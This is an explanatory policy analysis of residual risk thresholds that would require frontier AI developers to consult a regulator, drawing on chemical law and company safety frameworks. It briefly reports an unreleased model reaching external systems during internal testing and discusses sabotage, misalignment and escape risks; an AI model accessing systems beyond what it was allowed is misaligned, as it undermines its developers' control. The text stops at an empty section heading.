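# Residual Risk Thresholds for Consulting a Regulator Before Frontier AI Deployment

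## What a residual risk trigger is, and the laws and proposals it draws on

A residual risk trigger is a legal rule that requires a company to consult a regulator when its own assessment finds that a product or activity remains risky even after the company has taken precautions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has contained one since 2018, for organisations that plan risky uses of personal data. The appeal of such a rule for the most capable AI models is that a regulator could leave most releases alone and spend its time on those that their own developers still consider risky.

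Those models are called frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. The developer is the company that trains such a model and decides on its release. Legislators often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the line at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The AI company Anthropic, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a line at 10²⁵, a tenth as much, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. As a reason for concern, Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Such a model can help attackers find vulnerabilities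 as well as help defenders patch them.

### The terms, in one example

Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are taken into account. If a school wants to send thirty twelve-year-olds canoeing on a lake, the inherent risk is the danger of the trip with no precautions, which comes from cold deep water, children who swim badly and the lack of an adult who knows boats. The safeguards are the life jackets, the instructor, the rescue boat and the rule that nobody paddles in a strong wind. The residual risk is never zero, and two honest teachers can estimate it quite differently because it depends on whether the children keep their life jackets on.

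A frontier model's inherent risk is the risk of releasing it with no safeguards. Safeguards include refusal training (teaching the model to turn down dangerous requests), monitoring for misuse, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model).

Now suppose the county requires schools to contact its safety officer before any trip whose written assessment still shows a serious danger after precautions. That rule is the trigger, and the meaning of "serious" is the acceptance standard. The school's next step depends on the kind of duty the county has chosen. Under notification, the school sends the officer a form and can then go on the trip. Under consultation, it sends the full assessment and waits for a response, which may be only advice or, if the county's rules allow it, a refusal. Under approval, the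 school can't go until the officer agrees.

The difference between consultation and approval depends largely on what happens if the officer never answers. If two weeks of silence count as permission (lawyers call this deemed approval), an approval rule is close to a consultation rule.

The steps run in this order:

estimate → comparison with the acceptance standard → trigger → review → deadline → decision

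A developer estimates the residual risk of a model it plans to release and compares the estimate with the standard. If the estimate exceeds the standard, the developer must submit its case to the regulator. The regulator reviews the evidence, normally by a deadline, and then allows the release, attaches conditions or, if the law permits, forbids it. If the developer mistakenly puts the risk below the standard, the regulator never reviews the model, however good its staff. In the simplest version of the scheme, the developer makes both the estimate and the comparison alone, even though it wants to sell the model.

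### Two chemical laws

Chemical regulators have long experience of the later steps. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company that wants to make or import a chemical not on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory to file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. The notice covers the chemical's identity, the planned volume, the uses, the expected exposure of workers and any test data the company has, but the law sets no minimum package of tests. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding about risk, called an affirmative determination, on every notice before the chemical can go to market. Before that, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made such findings for about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from review, which left the companies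 free to sell. From the 2016 amendments to 1 April 2025, it completed 2,267 notices. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and companies withdrew 466 notices. The agency prohibited the chemical or held it back until the company produced more information in only 23 cases.

The EU's law is REACH, short for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company files a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and safe handling, and from ten tonnes a year it adds a chemical safety assessment. Unlike TSCA, REACH sets a list of required data that grows with the tonnage. In the evaluation stage that follows, ECHA checks a share of the dossiers, and national authorities look more closely at substances that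 raise concern. Authorisation applies to a short list of substances of very high concern. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission from the European Commission, unless an exemption applies or a timely application is still pending. Companies apply through ECHA, whose committees advise the Commission.

Neither TSCA nor REACH has a residual risk trigger in the strict sense. Companies must file under TSCA if a chemical is new and under REACH if its tonnage is high enough, whatever they think of the remaining risk. The two laws are therefore evidence mainly about review, deadlines and decisions, and GDPR is the better precedent for the trigger itself.

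### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

Chemicals and frontier AI are still alike in the ways that matter for a review. Companies keep releasing new products, nobody has long experience with them, and the maker holds most of the data. A chemical company knows its own process and test results, and an AI developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and how often users get past the safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as a response to this imbalance. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. TSCA adds a check before the first sale, when a refusal costs the company less and nobody outside it has yet been exposed to the hazard.

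The comparison is weaker here because a chemical doesn't change after a company files its notice, while developers may revise a model or its safeguards from week to week. By the end of a three-month review, the version under review may no longer exist. Both fields have a partial remedy. The EPA can require a new notice when a company wants to put a known chemical to a significant new use, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model. Those criteria look hard to write well, because a developer that loosens one misuse filter may raise the residual risk a lot without changing the model.

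Models are also easy to copy. Making a chemical takes a plant and raw materials, but anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost, and no regulator can recall them after a theft or an open release. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, though, the developer can withdraw it faster than a chemical company could clear a product from shops. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive. The case for review before release thus seems strongest where the weights are open or badly guarded.

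Probably the most serious difference is that a model's risk depends partly on the ingenuity of people trying to misuse it, while a solvent's toxicity does not. These people search for gaps in the model's safeguards, tell each other what they find and try again, so a good test result may not hold after release. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers harms that need no malicious user, such as those from a model that escapes its developer's control.

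### The AI documents and their status

US federal policy on frontier models in December 2026 consists of voluntary arrangements and unpassed bills. The main arrangement rests on the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, and that developers may then volunteer to give the government a 30-day window with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not require developers to get a license. The White House finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

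What has happened since may not be fully voluntary. By late June, O'Brien reported, OpenAI was offering its GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the administration had approved, and Anthropic was redeploying one of its withdrawn models to a small group with the government's permission. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private releases, but two other people told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

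Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House in September. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signers have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

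In Congress, a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, the last step listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version, so far without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the revision would leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding duties on the same subjects. It also covers two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a discussion draft of the SAFE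 AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Document | Author | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | 2 June 2026 | In force; developers take part voluntarily |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four others | 23 July 2026; Trahan's revision followed | Bill, not law |
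| *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* | OpenAI | 3 June 2026 | Company proposal, no legal force |
| Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic | June 2026 | Company proposal, no legal force |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary; signers use it to show that they comply with the Act |
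| SB 53 (California) | State legislature | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State legislature | December 2025 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | State legislature | 2026 | Signed |

Most of these documents are about disclosure or testing. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois is the only one of the three states that also requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would build a national framework on those state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic's proposal would go further and give the government legal authority to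 block dangerous deployments. It would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and pay for independent evaluation, but whether a company is covered would depend on computing power and money. Executive Order 14409 determines coverage by hacking ability, which is much closer to inherent than to residual risk.

Two of the nine documents base requirements partly on residual risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice agrees to release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. But the developer makes that judgment itself and need not wait for a reply, so this is notification rather than consultation. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal licence, to decide whether their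 precautions are adequate for the risk. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. This trigger does involve a regulator, but only in an emergency, and the referral could come well after release. None of the nine documents requires a developer to consult a regulator before release because its own assessment shows a high residual risk.

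## Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

A careful estimate of residual risk has six parts: a harm scenario, the model's capability, the number of people who would try to misuse it (or, for accidents, how often the model fails by itself), the effectiveness of the safeguards, the severity of the harm, and the uncertainty in all of these. Nuclear engineers have estimated risk in roughly this way since the 1970s, but they have long records of pump and valve failures. For frontier models, the evidence on capability is decent, the evidence on safeguards is patchy, and there is almost none on how many people would attempt misuse.

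### The steps, with invented numbers

The harm scenario sets out who does what with the model and how people come to harm. For example, a developer might worry that a small group with some laboratory training will use its model to make a biological weapon. The estimate can cover only scenarios that somebody thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight claims in its case on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend.

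The next step is to estimate capability, or how much the model would help such a group if it had no safeguards. Developers test this with exams, practical tasks, and trials in which some volunteers have the model and others have only a search engine. The estimate uses the difference between the two sets of trial results, since a few groups might succeed without the model.

The attacker rate is the number of groups that would seriously try to cause a catastrophe in a year. If ten groups would try, and the unprotected model would give each an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the inherent risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the danger comes from the model itself, a failure rate replaces the attacker rate. The failure rate is how often the model does something dangerous per task, multiplied by the number of tasks it performs.

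Now the developer counts its safeguards and says that they stop 95 percent of these attacks.

inherent risk × share of attacks that get through = residual risk

1 in 1,000 × 5 percent = 1 in 20,000

The 95 percent is itself an estimate. If the evidence fits anything from 80 to 99 percent, and the law sets the threshold for consultation at 1 in 10,000, the results look like this:

| Share of attacks the safeguards stop | Share that gets through | Residual risk per year | Above 1 in 10,000? |
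|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent (optimistic) | 1 percent | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| 95 percent (central) | 5 percent | 1 in 20,000 | No |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the threshold |
| 80 percent (pessimistic) | 20 percent | 1 in 5,000 | Yes |

The pessimistic bound exceeds the threshold for consulting the regulator, but the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 does not. If the law doesn't specify which figure counts, a developer can honestly report the central estimate and never contact the regulator.

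The result changes so much because residual risk depends on the share of attacks that get through. Raising the share blocked from 95 to 99 percent cuts the risk to a fifth, while a drop from 95 to 80 percent quadruples it. The risk reduction is hardest to estimate for safeguards that appear excellent, because distinguishing a 95 percent block rate from a 99 percent one takes many tests.

The 95 percent in the calculation above should be the share of attackers stopped, but a developer's tests usually measure the share of attempts stopped, and attackers can try again. If the safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts and a group makes 20 independent attempts without losing its account, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The residual risk is then about 1 in 1,600. Account bans lower that risk, and one forbidden answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Still,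 a developer that treated the per-attempt figure as a per-attacker figure could understate the risk more than tenfold.

The risk that remains after several safeguards depends on how often the same attacks get past all of them. Two filters that each stop 80 percent of attacks will together let through 4 percent if they fail independently, but 20 percent if every attack that gets past one also gets past the other.

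The estimated probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A model could easily pose a low risk of catastrophe under Anthropic's definition and a much higher risk under California's, so estimates from different developers aren't comparable until the law sets a definition.

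The last part, uncertainty, applies to every number, not only the safeguards. If three groups a year would try instead of ten, and the safeguards stop 99 percent, the residual risk is about 1 in 330,000. If thirty groups would try and the safeguards stop 80 percent, it is about 1 in 1,700, which is 200 times higher. Much of that difference has nothing to do with the model. An AI developer has little information about how many terrorist groups are interested in biology. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, which is a reason for a regulator to supply that number rather than accept each company's own estimate.

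### How three companies get from capability to risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for this judgment, and in all three a finding about capability comes first.

Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the original policy matched each capability level with required safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

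Under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and analyses the residual risk from each threat, which it describes as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". A model reaches one capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer should then make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will. Its chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

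A regulator could have checked the old list of safeguards fairly easily. The new test is closer to what a residual risk trigger needs, but two competent people could disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes this in the policy, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough. The Risk Reports also don't come out with each new model, although the company promises a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A duty to consult before every risky release would need more frequent estimates.

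The misalignment case in the August report is an example of such an argument. It has the same two parts as the calculation above, the chance that a model has a dangerous tendency and the chance that safeguards contain it. Anthropic calls hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Words like these need a fixed scale before anyone can multiply them or compare them with 1 in 10,000, and existing scales differ. "Very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10 percent in the UN climate panel's reports and 5 to 20 percent in the US intelligence agencies' standards.

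OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company judges how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place, and does not deploy a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of whether it plans to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends what safeguards each model needs. The Decoder reports that the company separates the evidence into Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, and that both inform the decision to deploy. This division is helpful because a regulator could dispute the evidence on safeguards without reopening the evidence on capabilities. The deployment standard lacks detail. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "super vague" on misuse and says it is very unclear how much assurance would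 be enough.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By 1 September the company had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A legal trigger could copy OpenAI's approach of counting uncertainty against release until there is better evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its safety framework.

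The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Once a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

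All three companies measure capability partly in numbers but assess residual risk by argument. That is defensible, since a figure like 1 in 20,000 would depend on a guess about attackers, and readers can at least see the reasoning in a written argument. But a law with a numerical threshold would require developers to produce a numerical estimate, which these frameworks don't, and the first estimates would probably be poor.

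Even capability tests are becoming less informative, because a test that every new model passes can't show how dangerous the newest one is. In the August report, as Axios noted, Anthropic had less confidence than before in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements.

The frameworks also contain an implicit choice between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Attackers would use that one, so a second model's marginal risk is close to zero, although its absolute risk hasn't changed. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided, as The Decoder notes, that overall risk does not rise. Anthropic also allows marginal arguments, but commits to acknowledging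 significant absolute risk anyway and requires approval from its board and an oversight trust if the marginal argument plays a major role. A trigger for consulting a regulator needs to use absolute risk, because otherwise each developer could point to the others and none would consult.

### Respirators that nobody wears

REACH, the EU chemicals law, makes companies do a more settled version of the same calculation. The company estimates how much of a substance people are exposed to and divides by the highest level at which it expects no harm:

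risk characterisation ratio = exposure ÷ no-effect level

If the ratio is above 1, the company must add protective measures or improve the estimate until it can show that the use is safe.

In an invented example, rats that breathe 100 milligrams of a solvent per cubic metre of air for 90 days show no harm. The company divides by 2.5 for differences between rats and people, by 5 for differences among workers, and by 2 because people may breathe the vapour for years. This gives a no-effect level of 4 milligrams. (A real assessment also adjusts for breathing rates and hours of work.) The factory air contains 10 milligrams, so the ratio of exposure to the no-effect level is 2.5. If every worker wears a mask that cuts exposure tenfold, to 1 milligram, the ratio falls to 0.25.

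That 0.25 is an estimate of residual risk. REACH lets the company count the masks as long as it includes them in the conditions of use it gives its customers. But if the workers wear their masks for only 60 percent of the shift, average exposure is 4.6 milligrams and the ratio is 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. A better mask would hardly help, because most of the exposure happens while the masks are off.

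The calculation has two advantages over anything available for frontier AI. A solvent has a dose below which nobody expects harm, and the dividing factors build caution into the estimate before anyone compares it with the limit. Help with a weapon has no equivalent safe dose, so an AI estimate has to use probabilities. It could still build in caution, though. For example, a regulator might require developers to use the low end of the range for any safeguard that they have not tested against skilled attackers.

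In the United States, the EPA and the chemical industry have argued for years about whether risk estimates should assume that workers wear protective equipment. Industry argues that federal workplace law requires employers to provide the equipment, so an estimate that leaves it out assumes they are breaking the law. Until 2021 the EPA often accepted this argument in reviews of new chemicals, and assumed that employers would follow the workplace rules and the manufacturer's safety data sheet.

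On 29 March 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that its reviews of new chemicals would stop assuming that workers had adequate protective equipment. Where gloves or respirators would remove a risk to workers, the agency would treat their absence as reasonably foreseeable and require them in a legally binding order. That June it applied similar reasoning to chemicals already on the market, on the grounds that workplace safety law does not cover some workers, such as the self-employed, that some employers ignore the rules, and that equipment doesn't protect people who use it incorrectly. A 2024 regulation required this approach in evaluations of existing chemicals. In September 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA proposed changing the regulation so that evaluations would again take account of protective equipment and other workplace controls.

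Industry is right that estimating risk as if workers wore no protective equipment exaggerates the danger in a well-run factory. Even so, the EPA's 2021 approach to new chemicals looks like the better model for AI. The EPA estimated the risk without gloves and then ordered companies to require them, which turned an assumed safeguard into a legal duty. The agency had to write more orders as a result.

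*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where paid contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the company could not detect the problem from its normal records.

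Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. The search therefore found little sign of misuse, though it would have missed any that the model couldn't recognise. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and downgraded its February assessment of its safeguards, in which it had given credit for a safeguard that part of the traffic never passed through.

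The estimate should therefore account for coverage. If a filter stops 95 percent of attacks where it runs, but runs on only 90 percent of the traffic, it stops 85.5 percent overall. In the invented example, this raises the residual risk from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,900, which is high enough to trigger consultation. This figure assumes that attacks are spread evenly across the traffic, so it understates the risk if attackers learn of an unfiltered route and use it.

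It seems sensible for a developer to credit a safeguard only if it has evidence that the safeguard is running on every route to the model and a duty to keep it running. Anthropic promises less than this. It will either keep its practices in line with its Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report, which may be months away.

Safeguards inside the company can fail too. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems in August after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it made the changes.

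### How the developers' estimates have held up

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. The early results were mixed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

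Anthropic's first full Risk Report, of February 2026, made a weaker case. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, and the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests after the model's release.

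The developer reached the right conclusion from a weak argument. This is a problem for a consultation trigger, because a regulator with only the file might have called for a full review of a model that posed little risk.

The August report raised a harder problem, involving Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which could bring on every other danger faster. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation of its research is plausibly a substantial cause. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

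The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

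The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used extensive internal data and estimated the pace of improvement at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had not worked on the study, wrote in her own name in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She noted that the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing that week.

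All of this can be explained without bad faith. Mowshowitz recounts that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Because the estimated range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold of 2, "not yet" and "plausibly yes" are both honest descriptions, but only "plausibly yes" would lead anyone to consult a regulator. A duty to report the whole range, with the arguments for the high end, would have prevented this understatement.

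It would not have let outsiders check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. An earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't discover that a filter was switched off.

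Nearly all of this evidence concerns Anthropic, because it published long risk reports and let METR examine them. The evidence does not show that Anthropic's estimates are worse than those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for which much less outside checking is available.

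## How much remaining risk is too much

An estimate of residual risk means little without an acceptance standard to compare it with, and existing standards disagree widely. With safeguards, the hypothetical model described earlier has a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, with a plausible range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. Suppose a successful attack with the model would kill 1,000 people. Under one standard, the developer might be allowed to release the model without safeguards, while under another the risk would be 50,000 times too high even with them.

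An acceptance standard can determine when a developer has to consult a regulator and what the regulator then allows. Most existing laws use their standard only to decide what to allow. A standard for triggering consultation can be cruder, because crossing it leads to a review rather than a ban.

### Risk alone

Under TSCA, the EPA judges a new chemical only by its risk. The test is whether the chemical presents "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", including to groups that are especially exposed or susceptible. The agency must decide this "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". That wording dates from the Lautenberg Act of 2016, which Congress passed partly because of long-standing concerns about the original law, according to Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. The statute, as govinfo prints it, allows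 three findings:

- The chemical "presents" an unreasonable risk, and the EPA must restrict or ban it.
- The information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation", or the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, or the company will make a lot of it and exposure will be substantial. The EPA must then issue an order that limits the chemical.
- The chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, and the company may start production.

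The finding of insufficient information looks especially useful for AI. A company gains nothing from a lack of data, because it can sell the chemical only on the terms of the order. Substantial volume and exposure are also enough for an order, even without evidence of a hazard. By analogy, a regulator could put conditions on a model because hundreds of millions of people would use it.

A regulator with TSCA's wording would probably not find that the invented model "presents" an unreasonable risk, though it legally could, since TSCA doesn't define "unreasonable". It could hardly find that the model is "not likely" to present one either, because the evidence on the safeguards fits anything from 80 to 99 percent. That leaves release under conditions, which is how the EPA has treated most of the chemicals it has allowed since 2016.

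The word "unreasonable" is vague, so a company may not know in advance whether its remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator's decisions can clarify the word, and the EPA has completed more than 2,000 reviews under this standard. An AI regulator would review a few dozen models a year at most, so clarifying it would take much longer.

New York's legislature used the same word for AI. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a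 crime if a person did it. The invented attack would clearly count. But no official had to make a finding before release, so the developer would decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable. It faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. City & State (2025) reported that legislative leaders strengthened the changes she first proposed, although the law would still largely adopt California's language. The amending bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The new version drops the deployment ban and concentrates on transparency and reporting (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier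 AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, but the act sets no level of risk at which they must withhold it.

### Risk weighed against benefit

REACH offers two routes to permission for a substance of very high concern. *Article 60 Granting of authorisations* (2016) obliges the European Commission to grant an authorisation if the risk "is adequately controlled", as documented in the applicant's chemical safety report. In practice, exposure must stay below a level at which no harm is expected. If the applicant can't show this, the Commission may still authorise the use, but only if its social and economic benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative is technically and economically viable. An EU court judgment on BAILII quotes this second test from the regulation's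 preamble.

REACH does not allow a substance to be authorised on the grounds of adequate control if nobody can determine a safe level for it. No amount of help with a biological weapon is safe, so a frontier model under similar rules would have to qualify by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

Most chemical applicants also take this route. According to ClientEarth's *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021), companies may be unable to demonstrate adequate control in the great majority of applications. ClientEarth argues that the level of risk the EU accepts therefore depends mainly on how it defines the benefits. ClientEarth campaigns for stricter chemical rules, but at least one case supports its complaint. In October 2014, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee found that a group of applicants had not shown adequate control of the risks to workers. The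 agency's socio-economic committee still concluded that the Commission could authorise the uses, despite deficiencies in the applicants' analysis of the benefits, according to another judgment on BAILII.

The FRONTIER Act also has a benefit test. In the July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office posted, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The definition includes no condition about alternatives and does not specify whose benefits count or how to measure them.

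This test is very lenient for the invented model. If a life counts as $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies use, an attack that kills 1,000 people does $10 billion of harm. With a 1 in 20,000 chance of such an attack each year, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. If the model brings its users $1 billion a year, the benefit is 2,000 times the expected harm. Without any safeguards, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm $10 million, but the benefit would still be 100 times larger. A developer could also argue that such a small probability is not "material", as the bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires, and that there is therefore nothing to weigh.

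If the attack instead killed 10 million people, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year even with the safeguards in place, and the model would fail the test. The result therefore depends on how bad a disaster the assessor imagines. For attacks of intermediate severity, the test gives a developer little reason to improve safeguards, because it compares total benefit with total risk. A valuable model can pass even when a cheap filter would remove most of the danger.

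REACH's condition about alternatives partly solves this problem. Suppose the developer could give vetted laboratories the full model and everyone else a version that refuses advanced biology questions. If this would deliver most of the benefits, a regulator could treat it as a suitable alternative and refuse the unrestricted release. An AI law that borrowed REACH's benefit test without this condition would leave out the test's most useful part.

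Benefits are also easy to inflate, because the developer profits from a high figure and nobody can check a forecast of medical discoveries. REACH is meant to limit this by putting the burden of proof on the applicant. As ChemSec's *Lost at SEA* describes, the applicant must show that the benefits exceed the risks, and the socio-economic committee then evaluates the applicant's analysis. Judging by the 2014 case, the burden can be lighter in practice.

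A rule that counted only the danger would block some models that save lives, because the same knowledge of viruses that makes a model dangerous can also help people make vaccines. A regulator could weigh the benefits once, when it sets the limit for all models, and leave them out of each later decision. Each developer would then have to estimate only the risk.

### A fixed probability

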